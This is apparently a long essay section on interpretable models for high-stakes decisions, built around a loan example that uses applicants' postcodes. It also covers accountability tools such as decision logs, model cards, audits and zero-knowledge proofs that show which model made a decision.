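Five steps lead to this conclusion:

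1. An explanation that imitates an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model produces them.
3. Opaque models invite mistakes in use, because people can't see which facts the model has counted or notice that one of them is wrong.
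4. For most high-stakes decisions, there is a readable model that is just as accurate.
5. Organisations should therefore use the readable model.

Some local explanations are exactly true, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. For example, "With low debt, the model would have approved" is true and doesn't imitate the loan model, although it has the flaw of leaving out the postcode.

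Rudin gives an example of a misdescription involving COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model that imitated its scores and relied on race, then accused COMPAS of relying on race too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

People can also make mistakes when using COMPAS. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

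The fourth step rests on what researchers call the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is close to that of the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

Because data are finite, many different models can come this close, and Rudin expects a large and varied set to include a simple one. For the loan decision, the shorter rule "approve everyone with a steady income" could be as accurate as the lender's, and it doesn't use the postcode.

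This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The reasoning also depends on the best model available. If a new opaque method beats every readable model by three percentage points, no readable model is within one point of the best.

### How readable models work

A scoring system gives points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold. The loan rule fits on a small card:

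| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 2 |
| Low debt | 1 |
| Lives in P | 1 |
| **Approve with** | **3 or more** |

An algorithm can learn a scorecard's points from data. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped develop, searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that predict well, with a penalty for each item used. One of its scorecards uses five items about age and past arrests to predict arrest within three years of release. The predicted risk for a score of $s$ is $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives a predicted risk of 73.1%.

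A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. As a rule list, the loan model reads:

1. If there is no steady income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is low, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the address is in P, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A small decision tree works in the same way but can branch in both directions at each question. To keep such models short, an algorithm can minimise the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms added conditions one at a time, and according to Rudin they might use 200 when five would be enough. CORELS finds the rule list that minimises this total, using mathematical shortcuts to rule out most candidates without evaluating them. On records from Broward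 County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find three rules about age, sex and prior offences that predict arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

Additive models allow more detail. They give each feature its own curve and add up the values:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

An additive model computes a score by adding up a contribution from each feature, which can be drawn as a curve. A lender could print the curve for debt, and an applicant could read off how much a debt of £8,000 lowers their score. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds the curves from many small trees. In a purely additive model, the effect of debt on the score can't depend on age unless the developer adds a separate surface for that pair of features.

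Monotonicity constraints restrict the direction in which an input can affect a model's output. For example, a developer can train a model so that its score never falls when income rises and nothing else changes. The model may still be too complicated to read, but this property is known to hold for every applicant.

### What people can check once they have the rule

The refused applicant scored 2 points and needed 3. They can check whether the lender recorded their income, debt and address correctly, and see that an address in P would have supplied the missing point. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to information about financial and economic circumstances, so the applicant can object specifically to the use of their address.

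An auditor can apply the card to all eight combinations without access to the lender's computers, and so work out the approval rates inside and outside P. If the auditor also knows how many people from each ethnic group live in P, and their incomes and debts, they can calculate the approval rate for each group.

A court can ask the lender to justify awarding a point for living in P, for instance with repayment records. The card doesn't contain that evidence, but the court can tell from it what to ask for. The court can also test whether the lender follows its own rule, because refusing even one applicant with a steady income and an address in P would contradict the card.

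### The cost in accuracy on tables

Most data about borrowers are tabular, and Rudin found little difference in performance between simple and complex methods on such data. The organisers of a 2018 competition on FICO credit data asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but an additive model that people could read did just as well and won a prize. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by Hand, in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The 2020 paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the improvement from each added complication.

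Since then, opaque methods have improved. Tabular foundation models learn in advance from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and can then predict from a new table without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

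| Method | Readable? | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | yes | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost (many trees combined) | no | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | no | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The EBM was within about two percentage points of CatBoost's accuracy everywhere and slightly ahead on BeyondArena, which supports Rudin's argument. But it was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2, which would mean 140 to 510 more wrong predictions per 10,000 decisions. The gap was wider for predicting amounts, where the EBM's typical error was 25% larger than TabICLv2's and 12% larger than CatBoost's. Each method was trained on at most 1,600 rows, so the results may differ for a lender with millions of records.

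Rudin warns that researchers often tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly, which makes gaps look larger than they are. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, tuned both kinds of model, so uneven tuning can't explain its results. The best EBM had a rating of 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, another method that combines trees. On the usual reading of such ratings, LightGBM would win on about 80% of datasets, but ratings count wins rather than margins, so an EBM could lose often but narrowly. Foundation models have since scored higher. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,676 for its own model on the same benchmark, which ranked only 11th among 99 methods.

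Averages also hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched the opaque method XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716, where 1 is perfect) but failed on another (0.358 against 0.974). A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so logistic regression failed there mostly because it relies on a weighted sum, not because it is readable, though a tree that accurate may be too large to read. On a third dataset, both readable methods scored well below XGBoost (0.224 and 0.448 against 0.638).

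A lender can't easily tell in advance which readable method will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting amounts. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, the study found no stable ranking, and the properties of a dataset didn't help predict which method would do best. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

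Rudin would object that all these comparisons hold the data fixed. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data, while readable models revealed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved accuracy much more. This is a good reason to build a readable model first, but a developer could then train an opaque model on the corrected data. Rudin's fourth step is therefore plausible for loans but needs testing on the lender's own records.

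### Images and text

Individual pixels have no meaning, so a points card or a rule list is useless for pictures. The usual explanation is a heat map of the regions that mattered. In one example from Rudin, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on the same photograph of a dog.

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing its parts with typical parts of pictures that it picked out during training, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To name a bird, the network scores how closely parts of the new picture resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted scores. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but not whether it matched them by colour or by shape.

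Readable decision rules are harder to use when the input is text. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) points out that a decision tree cannot replace a language model, and proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as a benefit claimant's income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, would then assess eligibility and send contradictory facts back for another look. A claimant could dispute a particular fact or link. The design has not been tested, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into variables its most uncertain part. Still, a claimant can check an extracted income against a payslip more easily than they can check a language model's reasoning.

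Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, tried to make the language model itself easier to inspect. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "formal tone". Just before the model chooses each word (strictly, each token), its internal state passes through a layer that splits it into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts the model learned for itself, and a remainder. The score for a possible word $y$ is then an exact sum:

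$$\ell_y = \text{labelled concepts} + \text{unlabelled concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

The model also learned by filling in hidden words, so it has a learned representation of a missing word. Integrated Gradients can use this representation as a natural baseline, whereas a loan application has no natural baseline.

The guarantee covers only the arithmetic of this last step. Most of the model comes before it, and nobody can read how that part turns a text into concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. A label may also be incomplete, as when a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. Before instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the word scores. But that figure includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber labelled ones three to one. The team could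 have removed the remainder, but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the average for six open models of similar size, which scored between 48.2% and 67.3% and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction tuning the gap was wider, with Steerling-8B scoring 33.6% against an average of about 45% for five such models. Because the models also differ in data and computing power, it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the concepts. The team got better evidence by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer reduced performance by a small, roughly fixed amount that didn't grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. All the models are far weaker than today's leading ones, so the effect at that level is unknown.

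### Where readable rules fall short

A rule can be easy to read and still be unfair. The first rule that CORELS found in the Florida data predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it uses sex and age, and can object to that.

A model can also be unreadable as a whole even when each part is readable. An additive model with 20 features has 20 curves, but those features form 190 possible pairs, and if a developer adds a surface for each pair, nobody can follow the whole model. In a rule list, the fortieth rule applies only to people who didn't match any of the first 39, so it can't be understood without them. Correlated features make the weights hard to interpret even in short models. Rudin notes that two linear models can be equally accurate with very different weights, so a low weight for the postcode doesn't show that postcodes are useless for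 predicting repayment.

Readability helps most when the reader already knows what a sensible rule would look like; otherwise, people may read a rule and miss the error in it. Doctors recognised that a model shouldn't treat asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia, but nobody could tell from an old credit scorecard whether its odd points for time at an address were a mistake. A monotonicity constraint would have removed the oddity even if it reflected a real pattern.

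Finally, a company may keep a readable rule secret. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish its model, and it has a reason to make the model complicated, because outsiders can easily reconstruct a simple one. Companies also say that secrecy prevents gaming. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person becomes a better risk. In the loan example, paying off a debt may well make someone a better borrower, but moving to P probably wouldn't, so location is both the item most open to gaming and the hardest to defend.

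Rudin suggests banning opaque models, including secret ones, for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker proposal looks easier to justify for lending because the accuracy gap between opaque and readable models varies so much between datasets. It would also produce the evidence needed to apply the ban.

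### Restricting a model so that its explanations hold

A lender that won't give up a complex model could restrict it just enough to make local explanations more reliable. Limits on depth or smoothness can make an explanation informative, but a monotonicity constraint is easier for an applicant to use. Suppose a lender guarantees that lower debt and higher income never hurt an application, and tells an applicant that they would have got the loan with a debt of £8,000. The applicant then knows that any smaller debt would also have been enough, as would a debt of £8,000 with a higher income, provided nothing else changed. Without the guarantee, the applicant would know only that a debt of exactly £8,000 would have been enough.

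The guarantee doesn't reveal everything the lender leaves out. If the small loan model's applicant knew that none of the three features could ever hurt, they could use the refusal and the counterfactual about low debt to work out the decision for four of the eight combinations instead of two. Those four don't include a steady income with high debt and an address in P, so the applicant still wouldn't learn about the postcode.

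Another approach is to give each case its own readable rule. Eisenberg and colleagues use a foundation model to find up to 400 similar past cases, then fit a weighted sum to all the data and adjust it to fit those cases. Unlike LIME's weighted sum, this one makes the prediction, so its coefficients are exact. The method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections and beat the EBM on all four. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that instead predicts a weighted average of past outcomes and shows the weight of each past case. On 55 datasets, the model was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of the opaque model it was based on.

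In both methods, an opaque model determines which past cases count as similar. Someone who suspects discrimination therefore can't conclude from a zero coefficient for the postcode that it had no effect, because the postcode may have determined which borrowers the applicant was compared with.

Rudin describes a model better suited to refusals, a list of conditions any one of which is enough for refusal. The loan model refuses anyone who has no steady income, or who has both high debt and an address outside P. The refused applicant meets only the second condition, so the lender would have to give that as the reason, including the postcode. That reason is exact, and the model refuses everyone else who meets the same condition. Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, each applicant would need to see only those they met. If an applicant also lacked a steady income, the lender could mention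 only the income unless it had to disclose every condition the applicant met.

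## Records and procedures that make a decision answerable

Outsiders can establish how a lender came to refuse an applicant if people kept the right records at the time and somebody has the power to demand them. This is possible even if nobody can interpret the lender's model or the lender keeps it secret. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls this traceability, which covers how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. A local explanation covers only how the system worked in one case. If it attributed the refusal to the applicant's postcode, it still wouldn't show who had allowed the model to use postcodes.

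*Accountability Capture* distinguishes between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about it, such as test reports and risk assessments. An investigator can compare the two. If the approved design lists only financial data but the log contains a postcode, somebody departed from the design.

### Logs and flight recorders

A decision log records what the system did in each case. Whenever the loan model runs, the software stores the applicant's file as the model received it, the model's version, the threshold, the output and the time. Anyone with access to that version can run the file again and check whether the decision is the same. In 2017 Winfield and Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots, the "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct an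 accident.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs so that regulators can check whether the systems operated as intended, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). For credit scoring, this requirement now takes effect in December 2027.

However, logs are ordinary computer files, and *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by Kroll and colleagues, points out that someone can rewrite them to show events that never happened. Organisations therefore restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to separate machines. These measures may stop a dishonest employee, but not a lender that controls both machines. Even an accurate log can't show whether the postcode should have counted in the decision.

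### Documents written before the first decision

Other records help outsiders judge whether a model suited its purpose. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A datasheet describes where data came from and what they are suitable for. A datasheet for the loan data should warn that they include no repayment records for refused applicants. A model card describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups, among other things. Neither document can show whether the model was right about a particular applicant. Whoever writes the document also chooses what to report, and a model card that gives approval rates only by sex and age would not reveal the gap between postcode P and everywhere else.

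Raji and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies audit their own systems before release. Auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect the project's documents, test the system and then weigh the risks. They can see code and data that outsiders can't, and can get a model changed before it harms anyone. In the loan model, they would quickly find the postcode rule. But they work for the lender, which may ignore their findings.

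"Design publicity", a proposal by Loi and colleagues (2021), would make some of this information public. As Buijsman describes it, an organisation publishes its system's goals, how it turned them into technical specifications, and how well the system meets them. The lender would have to disclose what it set the algorithm to optimise, how accurate and biased the model is, and how well human oversight and complaints procedures work. People could then object, for example, to how many good borrowers the lender is willing to refuse to avoid one default. Buijsman cautions that an acceptable system can still make a mistake about one person, who would learn nothing about that mistake from the published information.

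### Proving which model made the decision

None of these documents guarantees that the model an auditor examines is the one used to refuse the applicant. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes two cryptographic tools that can provide this guarantee.

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before it takes any applications, the lender computes a short string $c$ from its model $f$ and a long random number $r$, and publishes the string:

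$$c = \text{Com}(f;\, r)$$

Nobody can work out the model from $c$, and the lender can't later find a different model that matches it. The random number $r$ is essential because three yes-or-no features allow only 256 rules. Without $r$, anyone could compute all 256 strings and see which one the lender had published.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the lender proves that it knows a model $f$ and a number $r$ that match the published string, and that $f(x) = y$ for this applicant's file $x$ and decision $y$.

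With the small loan model, the lender could do something similar by listing the model's eight decisions, sealing each one separately and publishing the seals. To answer the refused applicant, it would open only the entry for a steady income, high debt and an address outside P, which contains "refuse". A real model has far too many possible credit files to list, so the lender has to prove the calculation itself. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the lender's software translates the calculation into a large set of equations, and the checker tests them with random challenges that a false result would almost certainly fail.

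Every applicant checks their proof against the same published string, so the lender can't use one model for some applicants and another for the rest. Because the lender published the string before it saw the applications, it also can't have changed the model to exclude a particular person. If the dispute reaches court, the judge can order the lender to reveal the model and check that it matches the string.

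This proof doesn't show the applicant how the postcode affected the decision, but a regulator could demand other proofs. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the person's gender were different. The lender couldn't prove the equivalent claim about this applicant's postcode, because the claim is false. To try, it would have to open the sealed list's entry for the same person in P, which contains "approve".

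These proofs cover only the calculation. If the file contains the wrong salary, the lender can prove that its model correctly processed the wrong salary. *Accountable Algorithms* also warns that a program can match its specification even if the specification is unlawful or bad policy. A lender might also have committed to meaningless data, or refuse to open the commitment. Outsiders would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. An authority could assume that the missing information was unfavorable to the lender, as American courts may do when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

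### Proving an explanation or the training

The same tools can show that a bank computed an explanation honestly. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank commits to its model and proves that it ran LIME correctly on that model, with settings it published or committed to in advance. The bank also commits to a random number, and the customer then sends another. The sum of the two determines which altered cases LIME uses, so the bank can't rerun LIME until it likes the result.

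This prevents some of the manipulation that makes explanations hard to trust in a dispute, but it doesn't improve LIME. LIME would still produce an innocent-looking explanation for a model that behaves harmlessly on artificial files, and the bank could prove that it had computed the explanation correctly. Yadav and colleagues assume that the model's architecture is public. A public architecture might expose a disguise built as a separate component, but not one that a neural network had learned.

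A proof that covered every change to a single feature would be more useful to the refused applicant. For the loan model, this would take only three more runs, each with its own proof.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) deals with an earlier stage, training. It presents a way to prove that a model came from running XGBoost, a popular method of combining decision trees, on a dataset the provider had committed to. The method checks the finished trees, for example that each split was the best one available, which takes less work than repeating the training. This rules out a hand-made model or secretly added data, but a model trained exactly as promised may still learn to rely on postcodes.

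### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes much longer than running the model, but checking one usually takes seconds at most. The table shows recent figures, which are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and security settings.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LIME explanation | Neural network | Up to 1.5 minutes | Yadav and colleagues |
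| Training on credit card data | XGBoost, 100 trees | 22 to 38 minutes | Melissaris and colleagues |
| Reading 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| Generating text | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues |

The training proof also requires the checker to take part throughout, exchanging 61 gigabytes of data with the provider, and nobody else can verify the result afterwards.

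Proving a single credit decision should take much less computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes a method for decision trees in which the computation grows with the number of features plus the depth of the tree. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 end points, but the proof only has to cover the applicant's path to one of them.

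Such proofs are harder to produce for language models. In tests reported by *zkComposer* (2026), one system needed 147.7 seconds to prove the computation behind 64 tokens, which the model had generated in under a tenth of a second. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged the cost for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. The Gemma 4 figure, from the company Attestable, suggests that this may change soon.

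*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, which commits to all of a network's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a full proof of a model with seven billion parameters, but a single check could presumably miss a deviation outside that path. Secure hardware that certifies which program it ran is also fast, but it requires people to trust the chip's manufacturer.

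A regulator that can order the lender to hand over its model may not need a zero-knowledge proof, because it can check the model against the published commitment and run it on the applicant's file. The proofs would be most useful to applicants and consumer groups, who can't order the lender to hand over its model.

### Building in ways to object

Contestability by design means building a system with a plan for how people will challenge its decisions. Buijsman cites Ploug and Holm (2020), who say a patient might contest an AI diagnosis over the data, bias, the system's performance, or its role in the decision. To contest the same four things about a loan refusal, the applicant would need the recorded file, approval rates by group, error rates and a note of what the loan officer did. The lender would also need a reviewer who can run the model again, answer a limited number of the applicant's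 questions and reverse the refusal.

Henin and Le Métayer (2021) go further and let people propose a different decision rule, which is then tested against the system's. The refused applicant could propose approving everyone with a steady income. But if the lender has always used the current model, it has no repayment records for the extra people this rule would approve. The proposal would fail for lack of evidence unless the lender made some trial loans.

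Buijsman raises a different objection. Even if the applicant finds a rule that would give them the loan, someone must still explain why that rule is better. This is difficult if nobody knows where the opaque model separates approvals from refusals.

### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman proposes avoiding this problem by not using an opaque model to recommend the final decision. The model would do other work, leaving a person to make a decision they can explain without referring to it. He gives three examples:

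- To help diagnose sepsis, a system suggests possible explanations and the tests that would best distinguish them. Doctors then base the diagnosis on the test results, which they know how to interpret.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either of them flagged a possible cancer. This saved work compared with using two radiologists, and also detected more cancers.
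- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without AI assistance, so a person can give the reasons for every rejection.

A lender could easily copy the insurer's procedure. The loan model would approve three of the eight combinations automatically, and an officer would decide the other five without seeing the model's output. The refused applicant would then get reasons from the officer who considered their file. The officer could also approve the loan if they thought a steady income was enough.

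But suppose the officer refuses because of the high debt. The software would have approved an applicant in P with the same income and debt before any officer saw the file. The officer could explain the refusal honestly without ever learning that the lender approves people with the same debt. Buijsman says that approved insurance claims don't need contesting, but that doesn't hold when the complaint is about unequal treatment. The lender would have to audit its automatic approvals for fairness as well as accuracy. Officers may also guess that the model's prediction was uncertain for any file that reaches them.

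### Replaying the loan refusal

Suppose the applicant complains to an ombudsman who can demand documents. To reconstruct the original automated refusal, the ombudsman would need these records:

| Record | Who makes it | When | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, threshold and permitted features | Managers | Before training | Who allowed the postcode, and why |
| Datasheet | Data team or supplier | Before training | Which borrowers the model learned from |
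| Test results and signed approval | Internal auditors and managers | Before release | What the lender knew about the model's faults |
| Model version and published commitment | Developer | At release | Which rule was in force |
| File, version, threshold and output | Lender's software | At the refusal | What the model did with this application |
| Note of any human review | Loan officer | At the refusal | Whether anyone could have overruled the model |
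| Explanation, with its method and settings | Lender | When it informs the applicant | What the applicant learned, and what the lender left out |
| Complaint, review and outcome | Reviewer | After the complaint | Whether the lender took the challenge seriously |

The ombudsman runs the logged version on the stored file and gets "refuse", so the software worked as designed. Changing only the address gives "approve", so the postcode mattered. The design document shows which manager permitted postcodes. The audit report shows that approval rates inside and outside P were unequal, and the signed approval shows that the managers released the model anyway.

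The records also show who within the lender must answer for the decision and what needs correcting. If a contractor had added the postcode without permission, the training records would not match the design document. If the file listed a debt the applicant had already repaid, the ombudsman would need to know who supplied that entry.

The ombudsman still has to decide whether using the postcode was acceptable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) notes that one technical definition of traceability already covers how far each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". But the records can't show whether that reason was good, or whether this applicant would have repaid.

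### When someone else holds the evidence

So far the lender has held all its own records, but companies often buy parts of the system from suppliers. Jankov and Piernot warned in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A company that uses an outside AI service may log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. The supplier may also update the model between the decision and the complaint, making it impossible to tell which version produced the result.

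Without its supplier's records, a lender can prove that it received a low score and refused the loan, but not why the score was low. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Singh, Cobbe and Norval argue that accountability therefore requires tracing data across organisations as well as inspecting models, an approach they call decision provenance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a similar chain of records from the source data to the effects of a decision, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. A lender can get these records only if its suppliers agree to keep and share them, so it needs to include this in their contracts before anyone complains.

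### Whether the documents are only for show

A company can fill in every template and still hide important information. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left empty.

Organisations' own records have problems too. *Accountability Capture* surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, recruited online from 21 countries. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 74% said it kept records to monitor or improve performance. But 16% had found problems such as missing details or inconsistencies, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people making mass changes to meet their performance targets and reversing them "after audits are done".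 Only 11% said outsiders had ever queried or challenged their records. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that many organisations keep records that outsiders rarely examine.

A false record is risky for a lender only if its author can't change it later and someone can compare it with other evidence, and better templates don't ensure either. If the lender published a cryptographic commitment to its log every day, a log altered before an audit would no longer match the published commitments. Staff could still enter false information, but an auditor could look for that by comparing the log with the letters applicants received. If a model card falsely lists only financial data as inputs, an auditor who can run the model can easily disprove it.

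A lender can also commission an internal audit, file the report and release the model unchanged. But if the auditors warned about the postcode and a manager signed the release anyway, the lender can't later tell a court that nobody knew. This gives the lender a reason not to commission an audit, so the law has to require one and give someone outside the lender the power to read the report.
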